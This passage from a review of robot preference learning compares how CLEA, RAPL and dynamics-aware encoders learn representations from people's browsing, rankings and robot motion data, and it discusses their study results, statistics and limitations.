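*The RoSiD Tool* (Dennler, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the design sessions that produced the records. Twenty-five students at the University of Southern California (USC) worked with Kuri, a small robot that the researchers had fitted with a screen and a backpack. Kuri would help them find things around the room, and it needed four signals: for waiting, searching, having an item in its backpack, and having found something it couldn't carry. Each signal combined a video on the screen, a sound and a head movement. The participants chose from 5,912 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements.

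Participants could choose behaviors in two ways. On one screen, they picked the best of three options or rejected all three. The other was a search page where they could filter a long list by keyword and play any entry on the robot. CLEA counts the behaviors a person played as explored and the listed ones they didn't play as ignored.

On average, a participant took about 73 exploratory actions of 9 seconds each and answered about 15 explicit queries of 27 seconds each. Each query presents three behaviors, so both methods take about nine seconds per behavior. The advantages of exploring are that people did more of it and that the behaviors they ignored took almost no time. People may also mind exploring less. USC's *capturing the data that users naturally emit*, a post about the project, reports that participants found the search fun and compared it to the video game series The Sims.

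CLEA still relied partly on explicit queries, because Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić used the query answers from these sessions to choose training settings such as the margin.

### How a browsing session becomes triplets

To build a triplet, the program picks one person's records and chooses either the explored or the ignored behaviors with equal probability. It draws two behaviors from the chosen group as the positives and one from the other group as the negative. As in SIRL, each positive serves as the anchor in turn. The researchers trained a separate encoder for each of the four signals and each of the three types of behavior.

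If a participant's 73 actions were spread evenly over these 12 combinations, they explored about six behaviors in each. Suppose the list for one combination also contained 94 ignored behaviors. The six explored behaviors form 15 pairs, and combining each pair with each ignored behavior gives 1,410 triplets. The ignored behaviors form 4,371 pairs, which give another 26,226 triplets when combined with each of the six explored behaviors. That makes 27,636 triplets, while a SIRL query produces one. But they all come from the same six choices, so they carry far less information than 27,636 separate answers.

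The triplets with two explored behaviors rest on the same reasoning as Schultz and Joachims's example of clicked and skipped search results. The triplets with two ignored behaviors need a stronger assumption, that two behaviors a person ignored are more similar to each other than to one the person explored. But people can ignore behaviors for opposite reasons. Someone who wants Kuri to nod at a medium speed might explore nods with speeds of 5 and 6 on a ten-point scale and ignore those with speeds of 1 and 10. CLEA then trains the encoder to place the slowest nod closer to the fastest than to a medium one.

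An embedding that recorded only the speed would violate this badly. The squared distance between the two ignored nods would be 81, while the medium nod with speed 5 would be only 16 from the slow one and 25 from the fast one. An encoder could satisfy the triplet by recording how far each speed is from 5.5, the midpoint of the speeds this person explored. Both ignored nods then get the value 4.5, and both explored ones get 0.5. This feature is good for predicting what this person likes, but it gives very slow and very fast nods the same embedding, so no reward head could rank slow nods above fast ones for a later user who wants slow nods and dislikes fast ones.

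Records from other people can correct this. If someone else explores nods with speeds of 1 and 2 and ignores the one with speed 10, their triplets push slow and fast nods apart. CLEA therefore depends on its users wanting different things, whereas one person's similarity answers can in principle reveal every feature that person cares about. CLEA's labels also contain some preference information, since people mostly play what they expect to like. Comparing the full method with training on the explored pairs alone would show how much the ignored pairs help or hurt.

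Most of the collection also received no positive label. For a given signal, 25 people explored about six videos each, which covers at most 150 of the 5,912 videos, or 2.5%. Whenever two of the remaining videos appear together in someone's list of ignored behaviors, CLEA pulls their embeddings together. This does little harm if new users have similar tastes to the first 25, and there is some evidence that they do. Dennler and colleagues clustered the signals that other participants had finally chosen and picked one suggestion from each cluster. The best of these suggestions was closer to the new person's eventual choice than the best of a random set, by 0.12 to 0.14 on a similarity scale from −1 to 1. But if someone has unusual wishes, the encoder may have learned to treat the behaviors that matter to them as similar.

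### What an ignored behavior means

A person may ignore a behavior because it doesn't suit them, or because they never saw it, having not scrolled far enough or having filtered it out by keyword. The search page also ranked its results based on the person's earlier query answers, and it represented behaviors using features from pretrained networks. Behaviors with similar features were therefore likely to appear near each other, so a person was more likely to explore them together. Some of what CLEA learned about similarity may come from the search page rather than the person.

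Dennler and colleagues also found that participants tended to favor either the queries or the search page. The number of exploratory actions averaged 73 but probably varied widely between participants, and people who relied on queries would have had less influence on the encoder.

Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić found that giving more weight to later actions in a session, when people may have a better idea of what they want, made no significant difference to test preference accuracy. They weighted each action by its position, so an action halfway through counted half as much as the last one. With weighting, the robot learned preferences faster in 23 of 45 comparisons. These included 7 of the 9 comparisons that used the shortest embeddings, but this could easily be chance (p = .09).

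### Forty-two new people

To evaluate the encoders, the researchers recruited 42 other people from the same university and asked them to rank behaviors for the four signals. They compared CLEA with an untrained random network, large pretrained models, an autoencoder and a variational autoencoder. They also tested two versions that trained on CLEA's triplets and on reconstruction at the same time, one using an ordinary autoencoder and the other a variational one.

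The researchers evaluated the representations on four criteria. To measure completeness, they trained a reward head for each person, with two hidden layers of 256 units, on top of the frozen encoder and recorded its test preference accuracy. To measure simplicity, they used a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers as the reward and tracked how well it matched the person's preferences over 100 simulated queries. This alignment score runs from −1 to 1 and is averaged over the whole sequence, so learning early raises it. They repeated this test for embeddings of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 numbers. Minimality was the alignment score for the 8-number embedding alone. To measure explainability, they had participants pick a favorite among signals generated with the different encoders.

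CLEA and its combination with an autoencoder beat all the other encoders on completeness for videos, and the combination beat all the others for sounds. For head movements, no encoder was significantly better than another, and the random network tied for the highest accuracy. A head movement is a short series of head and eye positions, so a random network may preserve enough of it for a flexible network on top to learn from.

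The alignment results are less clear. Across 15 combinations of three behavior types and five embedding lengths, a version of CLEA led in 13. The version with a variational autoencoder led in ten of these, the version with an ordinary autoencoder in two, and CLEA alone in one. In the supplementary results, however, when the three versions are compared with each other, the version with an ordinary autoencoder led in six combinations, the version with a variational autoencoder in six, and CLEA alone in three. Both sets of results favor using the exploratory actions, but they don't settle which version a designer should choose.

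The supplementary results also show how far the choice of measure can change the ranking:

| Version | Measure | Videos | Sounds | Head movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEA alone | Test preference accuracy | 95.5% | 88.7% | 97.6% |
| | Alignment, 8 numbers | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| CLEA with autoencoder | Test preference accuracy | 97.4% | 94.9% | 97.9% |
| | Alignment, 8 numbers | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
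| CLEA with variational autoencoder | Test preference accuracy | 81.0% | 80.0% | 93.6% |
| | Alignment, 8 numbers | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.00 |

The version with a variational autoencoder has the lowest accuracy of the three for every type of behavior but the highest alignment for sounds, probably largely because the two measures use different rewards. A variational autoencoder spreads its embeddings evenly around zero, which may suit a weighted sum, but its penalty and noise can destroy detail that a flexible head would have used. The alignment scores are low in absolute terms. By this measure, CLEA alone, with embeddings of eight numbers, learned almost nothing useful about people's preferences for videos or sounds.

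On explainability, participants picked the signal generated with CLEA alone 16 times, significantly more often than chance (p < .001). None of the other encoders, including the combined versions, differed significantly from chance. However, this measures whether an encoder led to a signal people liked, whereas Bobu and colleagues, in their survey, meant whether people could understand an encoder's embedding.

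### Is a separate encoder worth training?

The researchers also tried learning each person's reward directly from the raw videos, sounds and movements. They started with a randomly initialized network and trained all of its weights on that person's rankings. This reached 93.8% accuracy for videos and 90.2% for sounds, compared with 97.3% and 94.0% for CLEA with an autoencoder. For both videos and sounds, it also beat the self-supervised encoders, which were trained only on reconstruction and then frozen.

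For head movements, direct learning reached only 56.9%, not far above guessing, while a frozen random network tied for the best result. Both started with random weights, but direct learning also adjusted the encoder. With only about ten ranking tasks per person, it fitted chance patterns in the training answers. In the SIRL simulations, however, the random network did better when its weights were adjusted using preference answers. Whether to freeze an encoder therefore appears to depend on the amount of preference data as well as the encoder's quality.

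### When reconstruction helps and when it hurts

Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić illustrate the weakness of reconstruction with fearful and excited gestures, which have similar joint positions. An autoencoder therefore places them close together, but a person who wants Kuri to look excited would be unhappy if it looked afraid. The gestures may differ only in small aspects of timing or posture that barely affect the reconstruction error.

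A similar problem occurs with images. The researchers took an image that a participant had chosen for the searching signal and looked up its nearest neighbors in each embedding. Self-supervised encoders returned images with a similar square layout, while CLEA returned other images that looked like maps. For the signal that Kuri had found something out of reach, the participant had chosen a light bulb. The autoencoder returned another light bulb, while CLEA returned books and a pin marking a location. These are a few selected examples, but they illustrate how the triplets add information that the pixels lack, such as the fact that people had explored the books and the light bulb for the same purpose.

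Still, adding reconstruction to CLEA often helped. When each video was represented by eight numbers, it raised alignment from about zero to 0.44, probably because people had explored only a small number of videos. The triplets provide little information about most of the collection, so without reconstruction, training does not push the encoder to keep the differences among videos that people ignored. Reconstruction preserves some of these differences, including some that matter to a new person.

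For head movements, adding reconstruction to the shortest embedding, which has eight numbers, lowered alignment from 0.29 to 0.09 with an ordinary autoencoder and to zero with a variational one. With 64 numbers, alignment was 0.42 without reconstruction and 0.40 with either autoencoder. This suggests that eight numbers may be too few to hold both the joint positions and what the gesture expresses, while 64 leave room for both. SIRL's optional pre-training instead puts reconstruction first, so similarity training can then overwrite what it learned. Nobody appears to have compared the two arrangements on the same data.

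Evidence from outside robotics is also mixed. In *Bayesian Optimization of High-Dimensional Outputs with Human Feedback*, Feng et al. (2024) searched for the output a decision-maker would like best, using an embedding trained both to reconstruct the outputs and to predict the person's judgments. This method clearly outperformed earlier ones, which is consistent with the better results for CLEA's combined versions. In *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, Eichelbeck et al. (2026) found that reconstruction alone can be enough. Learning people's preferences for rental homes in an autoencoder's embedding improved the accuracy of pairwise rankings by 12%. A rental listing probably consists largely of things tenants care about, such as price and size, so an encoder that preserves the data also preserves the relevant features. This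 isn't guaranteed for an encoder that preserves the joint angles of a gesture.

Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić also added random noise to the embeddings to imitate the errors an encoder might make on unfamiliar behaviors. CLEA with an autoencoder remained the most accurate for videos at every noise level and was the least sensitive to noise for sounds. For head movements, CLEA without the autoencoder was the most robust to noise.

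### New people, but the same robot and signals

The 42 people who evaluated CLEA had not helped train it, so the results are good evidence that a representation can transfer to new users. This is a stricter test than the SIRL study's, which left out one person in ten. Nobody had told the participants in CLEA's design sessions which features mattered, and they were choosing signals for a robot they were about to use.

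But both groups came from one university and were mostly in their twenties, and the behaviors came from the same collections. Each signal had its own encoder, so the study didn't test whether what people explored for the waiting signal would help with the searching signal. It also used only one robot, Kuri. The videos and sounds could play on another robot, but the encoder for head movements was built for Kuri's head and eyes and would need retraining for a different body.

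The study also did not compare CLEA with similarity queries, the comparison that matters most for anyone choosing between them. A fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of time. The exploratory actions took each person about 11 minutes. If a similarity query takes 27 seconds, as in the design session, the same time would yield about 24 answers per person and 600 in total. With 12 encoders, each would get 50 answers, fewer than the 100 with which SIRL was still at chance on the simulated arm. But SIRL doesn't tie similarity to a task, so it could use one encoder per type of behavior for all four signals, with 200 answers each. It is unknown whether that would be enough for videos or gestures. This rough calculation also counts exploring only as time spent collecting data, although the participants got the signals they wanted out of it.

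This approach requires a collection of options for users to explore. Kuri's designers had thousands of ready-made videos and sounds that people could judge in seconds. A home robot that carries mugs has no such catalog, and few owners would browse arm movements for pleasure. An interface could offer recorded movements with pictures and keywords, but someone would have to build the collection and make sure it covers what owners care about.

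As of December 2026, no one appears to have repeated the CLEA study or applied the method to another robot. In the CMA-ES-IG study, Dennler and colleagues represented the social robot's happy, sad and angry gestures with a plain six-output autoencoder trained on 1,500 sampled gestures, although this is close to the case where the CLEA paper had warned about reconstruction. An autoencoder needs only the gestures, while CLEA would have required new design sessions. Dennler and colleagues name the reliance on a separate representation for each task as a limitation, and list CLEA among the techniques that might help overcome it.

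*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) instead lets people correct a robot's features in words. It cites CLEA to support the point that clearing up ambiguous feedback can take more data than non-experts can practically provide. Correcting features in words works best when people can say what matters, for example that the robot should avoid a laptop. It is harder to explain why one tilt of the head looks excited and another afraid, so records of what people try out may still help in such cases.

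## Camera images and physical robots

The simulated arm in the SIRL study received the position of every object as numbers. A home robot usually has to work from camera images, which don't directly provide measurements such as the distance between a mug and a laptop. In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues introduced Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL) for this case. RAPL takes a vision encoder already trained on ordinary photographs and adjusts it using people's rankings of robot videos. They first tested it in simulation, then extended it to a physical arm in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*.

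### Ranking videos instead of pairing them

A RAPL query shows a person three videos, which they rank from best to worst for the task instead of picking the two most alike. The robot then treats the best video as the anchor, the second-best as the positive and the worst as the negative, assuming that the second-best video resembles the best one more than the worst one does. Similarity in RAPL therefore means being about equally good, unlike in SIRL.

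The two meanings differ when a movement can be good for different reasons. Suppose the owner wants the mug far from the laptop and high above the table today (R = d + h), but far from the laptop and low on another day (R = d − h).

| Trajectory | Laptop distance d | Height h | Reward today, d + h | Reward later, d − h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
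| C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

An owner who weighs both features equally would pick A and C as the two most alike, since they differ only by 10 cm in height. The same owner, when asked for a ranking, ties A and B for first place and puts C last. Training then uses either A or B as the anchor, pulls the other toward it and pushes C away.

An encoder that outputs only d + h satisfies this ranking and every other ranking for today's reward, because the second-best reward always lies between the best and the worst. But like the earlier encoder that kept only 2d + 4h, it loses a difference that matters for a later reward. It gives A and B the same embedding, although A should receive a much higher reward than B once the owner wants the mug low.

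Training may not erase the separate features completely, because an encoder that stretches d + h and keeps d − h at a small scale also fits nearly all the rankings. But the rankings don't train the encoder to keep d − h. Tian and colleagues tested each encoder only on the preference it was trained on, so it seems safest to assume that a new preference needs new rankings.

### From a ranking to a reward

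For most experiments, the encoder was ResNet-18, an image-recognition network trained on ImageNet photographs. The researchers replaced its final classification layer with a linear layer that outputs 32 numbers, and trained only that layer. The new layer takes 512 numbers as input, so RAPL adjusts about 16,000 weights, compared with roughly 3.1 million in SIRL's encoder for the arm. Training only this layer probably helps explain why a few dozen rankings can make a difference, but it also means that RAPL can only recombine visual features the network already computes.

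The encoder processes one frame at a time and turns a video into a sequence of embeddings. Given some distance D between two such sequences, RAPL models the probability that the person ranks video i first, j second and k third as

P(i, j, k) = e^(−D(i, j)) / (e^(−D(i, j)) + e^(−D(i, k)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with negative distances in place of rewards. If the second-best video is 0.5 from the best and the worst is 1.5 from it, the probability is 73%. Training adjusts the encoder to maximize the probability of the person's rankings. There is no margin, so rankings that the encoder already gets right still have some influence.

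RAPL computes D with optimal transport, a method for moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. In a ten-frame video, each frame holds a tenth of the weight. A transport plan μ specifies how much of that weight goes to each frame of the other video, and every frame there must end up with exactly a tenth. Moving weight costs more the less alike the two frames are, as measured, for instance, by the angle between their embeddings. D is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

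D = min over μ of Σ c(t, t′) × μ(t, t′)

Here c(t, t′) is the cost of matching frame t of one video with frame t′ of the other. The extended paper prints a minus sign in front of this sum, which would make the least similar videos count as the closest. The rest of the method makes sense only without the minus sign.

Suppose the robot repeats a preferred movement exactly but pauses for one frame at the start, so the recording misses the movement's last frame. Suppose also that the distance between any two different frames is 1. Compared frame by frame, the videos differ in nine of ten frames, so their distance is 0.9. Optimal transport matches nine frames with identical ones, and only the leftover pair adds to the distance, so D is 0.1. *See to Touch* (2023), which used the same kind of reward for dexterous manipulation, makes this point about movements that start slightly late. In practice,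 RAPL adds a term that spreads each frame's weight over several matches, which makes the plan much faster to compute.

The reward is computed from the same plan. After each attempt, the program finds the closest of ten preferred videos and gives each frame of the attempt a reward equal to the negative of its share of the transport cost. The reward is higher when the robot's frames more closely match those of a video the person liked.

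RAPL has no reward head to train, so all the human feedback trains the encoder. But RAPL still needs preferred videos to compare with after training, while direct reward learning, in which a network maps each image to a score, does not. Comparisons between the two methods are therefore not entirely fair, even when both use the same rankings.

### Movements in the wrong order

Optimal transport tolerates short pauses, but it also ignores the order of frames. If the robot performs a preferred movement backward, each frame still has an identical counterpart and the transport cost is zero. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, pointed out that earlier work had mostly overlooked this. Their version matches a frame only with frames from about the same time in the other video, which takes some account of order but assumes that both videos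 run at a similar pace.

Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, tested what happens when the pace differs. In ten simulated tasks, such as opening a door or a window, they sped up the last four-fifths of each demonstration by a factor of five to ten. Robots trained with the ordinary transport reward achieved on average 4% of the expert's return, compared with 11% for Fu and colleagues' version and 50% for Huey and colleagues' own reward. Huey and colleagues' reward estimates the probability that the robot has covered all the earlier frames of the demonstration in order and has now arrived at the last one.

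These experiments used an off-the-shelf encoder, so they are evidence against RAPL's reward formula, not against encoders tuned on rankings. RAPL's own simulated tasks mostly involve pushing objects to a goal, and a robot that starts far from the goal has little chance to do that in the wrong order. Order matters more if the robot should put a lid on the mug before carrying it past the laptop. Frame matching can still work there, because a mug in midair looks different with a lid on. It fails when no single frame shows the order of the steps, for example when the robot has to press two identical-looking buttons in a particular sequence.

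### Simulated tests

For the simulations, Tian and colleagues used a program that ranked videos by a known reward without error. It drew its triplets at random from a collection in which low, medium and high rewards were about equally common. Only the reward depended on the images. The policy, the network that chooses the robot's movements, received the true state of the scene, so that differences in success would come from the reward rather than from how well the policy interpreted images.

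The simpler tests used X-Magical, a two-dimensional toy world where an agent pushes objects into a goal region. In one task, the user wanted the agent and the object to stay out of an off-limits zone. In the other, the user wanted two objects pushed together instead of one at a time. With 150 ranked triplets, RAPL led to success rates of about 80% on the first task and 60% on the second, roughly the same as training on the true reward. In the off-limits task, RAPL reached 70% success after 10 epochs of training, while training on the true reward took 100. This suggests that a learned reward can give a robot better guidance along the way than the true reward.

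One comparison method used temporal cycle-consistency, a self-supervised technique that learns to match frames from the same stage of different demonstrations. The resulting encoder measures progress toward the goal, so it gave high rewards to an agent that pushed the object straight through the off-limits zone. When the researchers removed the preference for grouping, leaving only progress to learn, RAPL with 150 rankings did about as well as this method with 500 demonstrations.

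Direct reward learning was competitive with RAPL in the toy world but not with a simulated Franka arm, a common research robot. The arm had to push two objects together to a goal region. RAPL succeeded about 70% of the time, close to the result with the true reward, while no other method got much beyond 10%. A harder version added cubes that the arm should leave alone and colors irrelevant to the preference. RAPL succeeded about 65% of the time in this version, and the other methods stayed near or below 10%.

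Several of these competitors used the same transport reward with a different encoder, so the reward formula cannot explain why RAPL did better. The researchers also checked how closely each learned reward followed the true one over the course of a video. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The averages cover 100 videos:

| Source of the reward | Franka, two objects | Franka, cluttered table | Kuka arm, two objects |
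|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Direct reward learning | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Encoder trained to fill in masked images | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| The same, tuned on images of the task | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Encoder trained on ImageNet | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| Encoder trained on first-person videos of people (R3M) | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |

The ImageNet encoder is the most useful comparison because RAPL starts from the same kind of network. Before tuning, the encoder's reward was uncorrelated with what the user wanted, and tuning on 150 rankings raised the correlation to about 0.6. Tuning on images of the task without any rankings helped much less. Tian and colleagues suspect that the masked-image encoder retains the information needed to restore pixels, which is of little use for telling whether two objects are moving together.

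Fewer rankings also worked to some extent:

| Ranked triplets | Success rate of the Franka arm |
|---|---|
| 25 | about 45% |
| 50 | about 58% |
| 100 | about 65% |
| 150 | about 70% |

SIRL's encoder still performed at chance with 100 answers, but this doesn't show that rankings are a better type of question to ask people. RAPL started with a pre-trained network and had only one preference to learn, while SIRL started from random weights and had to support 20 different rewards.

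With direct reward learning, the arm learned to satisfy the wrong reward. After 350 epochs of training, its behavior scored highly under the learned reward, but its true success rate was close to zero. Heat maps of the images suggest that this happened because the network responded to the arm and the background, while RAPL's encoder responded mainly to the objects and the goal region. Doubling the data to 300 rankings shifted some of the network's attention to the objects and raised the success rate slightly, but it remained far below RAPL's with 150 rankings.

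The comparison may somewhat disadvantage direct reward learning. Both methods trained only the last linear layer, which could limit direct reward learning more because its network must score a single image, while the other method compares entire videos. With more trainable layers, direct reward learning might have done better or overfitted to the 150 rankings.

### Moving to another robot

Reusing a learned reward on a new robot would save people from ranking videos again. Tian and colleagues tuned an encoder on ranked videos of the simulated Franka arm, then used its reward to train a different arm, a Kuka, with no new rankings. The Kuka did about as well as one trained on the true reward, while the other learned rewards produced almost no successes. The reward's correlation with the true reward fell only from 0.59 on the Franka to 0.47 on the Kuka.

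In the toy world, the encoder learned from videos of an agent shaped like a short stick. A medium-length stick then used the encoder to push two objects together and succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the short stick. The longer stick is better suited to the job, so the reward seems to have described the task rather than the short stick's way of doing it. The original paper reports a 33% improvement, which is the relative change, and the extended paper reports 20%, which is the same change in percentage points.

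The ranking procedure may encourage this kind of transfer. The same arm appears in both good and bad videos, so its color and shape don't help predict the rankings, and training does little to make the encoder represent them. But the scene and the preference stayed the same in all these tests, and a Franka and a Kuka are both single arms that move in similar ways. The results don't show what happens when the new robot cannot carry out the preferred movement, or when the owner's preference changes along with the robot.

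An outside test, reported by Mattson, Aribandi and Brown in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, was less favorable. It also used the toy world, where an agent had to push three blocks into a goal region. They trained on three agents and tested on a fourth. Their videos included many failures, and the simulated feedback was based on how many blocks each agent had delivered.

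| Training method | Pairs of videos ranked correctly | How well the new agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference learning | 85% | Well |
| Cycle-consistency, all videos together | 75% | Hardly moved a block toward the goal |
| Cycle-consistency within groups of similar quality | 71% | Almost as well as with direct preference learning |
| Ranked triplets, as in RAPL | 67% | Poorly |

The triplet method was the least accurate, although it trained on 128,000 triplets, drawn with repetition, while direct learning used 5,000 preference labels. Mattson and colleagues call this surprising and offer as explanations the large share of failed attempts and their own changes to the method. They replaced optimal transport with Euclidean distance, and rewarded the agent for getting close to an average goal image instead of matching a preferred video. Their study is therefore not a replication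 of RAPL, but it shows that ranked triplets are not enough by themselves, and that the choice of distance and reward may account for a good part of RAPL's success.

In their table, sorting videos into groups by quality gave a lower accuracy than using cycle-consistency on all of them, yet it led the new agent to learn far better. This is another reason not to read too much into the correlations above.

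Most recent work on transfer between bodies relies on paired videos of a person and a robot doing the same task, rather than on human judgments. *HARP-VLA* (2026) adapts a vision encoder so that the embedding of a robot video moves closer to that of the matching human video while remaining distinct from other pairs. *Frame-Level Temporal Alignment for Human-to-Robot Visual Adaptation* (2026) uses such pairs without labels for which frames correspond. *BATCH* (2026) matches frames between human and robot videos and notes that a movement can pass through similar states more than once. A frame then has several plausible matches, and averaging them can produce an embedding that fits none. Paired videos can teach a robot which moments of a task correspond, but not which of two successful ways of doing the task its owner prefers.

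### Cups, forks and bags of chips

Tian and colleagues ran their hardware tests on a Franka arm that could already do three tasks, though not always in the way the user liked. The user wanted it to pick up a cup by the handle without touching the inside, pick up a fork by the handle and place it gently in a bowl, and lift a bag of chips by the edge without crushing the contents. A diffusion policy, which refines random noise step by step into a movement, controlled the arm. It had learned each task from 100 demonstrations that covered several ways of doing it.

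For each task, the user ranked 20 sets of videos of the arm at work. RAPL tuned its encoder on these rankings, and its reward then produced 200 synthetic rankings of further attempts. The researchers used the synthetic rankings to adjust the policy with direct preference optimization, which needs neither a simulator nor trial and error. For a preferred and a rejected movement from the same starting image, this method increases

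P = x^α / (x^α + y^α)

where x is the probability of the preferred movement divided by its probability under the original policy, y is the same ratio for the rejected movement, and α is a constant. Before training, both ratios are 1 and P is 50%. If the preferred movement becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, P rises to 80% with α = 1. The method mostly shifts probability among movements that the policy can already produce. It would not teach the arm to use the handle if no demonstration had ever shown that.

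The researchers then placed the objects in 15 random arrangements per task. Each time, the policy proposed 100 movements, a program grouped them into four types, and the arm carried out the most likely type. The user judged the result as good or bad. The scores are the share of good results:

| Source of the rankings used to adjust the policy | Human rankings per task | Cup | Fork | Bag of chips |
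|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Labeled by hand | 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RAPL | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Direct reward learning | 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Direct reward learning, more data | 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cycle-consistency encoder | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| R3M encoder | 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Masked-image encoder | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Fifteen attempts are enough to detect only large differences. RAPL's score of 0.8 on the cup means 12 successes out of 15, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 52% to 96%. The improvement over the original policy's 3 out of 15 is still unlikely to be chance (p = .003 by Fisher's exact test, calculated here from the published scores). For the fork and the bag, the same test gives p-values between .13 and .27, depending on how the published scores were rounded, so neither improvement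 is convincing on its own.

Across the three tasks, RAPL's policies had about 30 good results out of 45, compared with 12 for the original policies and about 12 for direct reward learning with 20 rankings. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Direct reward learning with 60 rankings had 22 or 23 good results, and 45 attempts are too few to say with confidence that RAPL is better. RAPL scored higher than the policy adjusted with hand-labeled rankings on the cup task, but only by one or two attempts.

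Tian and colleagues report a fivefold reduction in human preference data, based on the 20 rankings RAPL used and the 100 labeled by hand for comparison. But they chose 100 as a reference point and did not look for the smallest number that would have worked. Perhaps 50 hand-labeled rankings would have led to the same scores, which would make the reduction two and a half times. The two policies also trained on different amounts of data, because RAPL expanded its 20 rankings into 200. Compared with direct reward learning, the experiment supports at most a threefold reduction, because direct reward learning with 60 rankings had a somewhat lower total than RAPL, but the difference was not clear.

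Reducing the number of rankings matters more on hardware than in simulation because each one takes longer to collect. The researchers report that collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day. If that means eight hours, each ranking took 2.4 minutes, while people comparing short simulated clips for Christiano and colleagues needed only seconds per comparison. At 2.4 minutes each, 20 rankings would take 48 minutes and 100 would take four hours.

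The hardware tests provide little evidence about transfer, because each task had a single preference and its own rankings, and the researchers adjusted the same arm that appeared in the videos. RAPL's most striking result, the transfer to a new robot, so far comes only from simulation.

### Work since RAPL

Later researchers have mostly kept the goal of adjusting a robot's policy to people's preferences but dropped the separate step of tuning an encoder. *FDPP* (2025) fine-tunes diffusion policies to human preferences and reports that a suitably weighted penalty for departing from the original policy keeps the robot from forgetting its task. Longer real-world tests are left to future work. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) focuses on soft objects such as cloth, which are hard to simulate.

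*RoDiF* (2026) handles human feedback that is partly wrong, a problem that did not arise with RAPL's error-free simulated judge. It also has to spread one judgment over a whole movement, because people cannot practically label every step. It therefore assumes that each step of the preferred movement is probably better than the corresponding step of the other. That is doubtful when a robot carries a mug perfectly but sets it down in the wrong place. RAPL avoids this assumption by comparing entire videos.

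Comparisons are also hard to collect on physical robots. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that recording pairs of movements under the same conditions is infeasible in real-world settings, because someone would have to restore the scene between attempts. Its method instead learns from the moments when a person steps in to correct the robot. SIRL's similarity queries would depend less on restoring the scene, since two movements can be similar even if they start in different places.

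Researchers still train encoders on human triplets, but for other purposes. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* evaluated its encoder for videos of social situations on 50 clips that appeared in none of the training triplets, a stricter test than SIRL's.

In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026), people instead see three generated images and pick the odd one out, either overall or in a named aspect. Five people judge each triplet. The model takes the aspect as an input, so the same two images can be close in one respect and far apart in another. A robot encoder built this way could treat trajectories A and C as alike in laptop distance and still distinguish their heights. It would not have to merge A and B just because they are equally good today, but someone would still have to name the aspects.

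As of December 2026, no one appears to have tuned a robot's vision encoder on similarity judgments that leave preference out. A direct test would be to tune two copies of the same pre-trained encoder, one on a group's rankings and the other on the same group's similarity judgments, and then reverse one of the group's preferences.

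## Encoders trained without similarity queries

The only self-supervised encoder in the SIRL simulations was a variational autoencoder, which did very badly on the robot arm. Researchers have since found better ways to train an encoder without similarity queries, using either recordings of how a robot moves or the preference answers that the robot needs anyway. In simulation, several of these methods need fewer preference answers than their predecessors. That makes similarity queries harder to justify than in 2023, although nobody appears to have compared them with the newer encoders.

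### Predicting what happens next

*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2023) trains an encoder to predict the results of a robot's actions. The encoder turns the current state and action into an embedding, and a simple layer on top predicts the embedding of the next state. Every step the robot takes is a training example, so this stage needs no human labels. Metcalf and colleagues then fit a linear reward on the same embedding to the preference answers. They suspect that people judge outcomes more than individual actions. If so, an encoder that groups actions by outcome should help a reward generalize from few answers.

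They tried two training objectives. The distillation version pulls the predicted embedding toward the actual one, while the contrastive version has to pick the actual next state out of a batch. Both build on PEBBLE, an established method that alternates between asking preference queries and training the robot. A simulated judge answered the queries. In these results, a robot trained on the true reward would score 1:

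| Task | PEBBLE, 500 answers | PEBBLE, 50 answers | Distillation, 50 answers | Contrastive, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, walking | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Cheetah, running | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

Metcalf and colleagues report that 50 answers were as good as 500 had been for existing methods. These figures support that only for the distillation version on the four-legged robot. On the other two tasks, the better version with 50 answers reached 89% and 81% of PEBBLE's score with 500. The improvement over PEBBLE with 50 answers is still large, and it seems to come from predicting movement rather than from self-supervision in general. When the walker learned from images, training the encoder on altered copies of the images barely changed the score with 50 answers.

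The gains were smaller for a simulated arm, which is more like the robot in the mug example. With 2,500 answers, the contrastive version raised the score from 0.37 to 0.49 for pressing a button and from 0.15 to 0.21 for sweeping an object into a target area. The distillation version collapsed, giving every state the same embedding. Consecutive states in these scenes are so similar that a constant embedding predicts the next one almost perfectly. A kitchen could cause the same problem, because most of it stays still while the arm moves.

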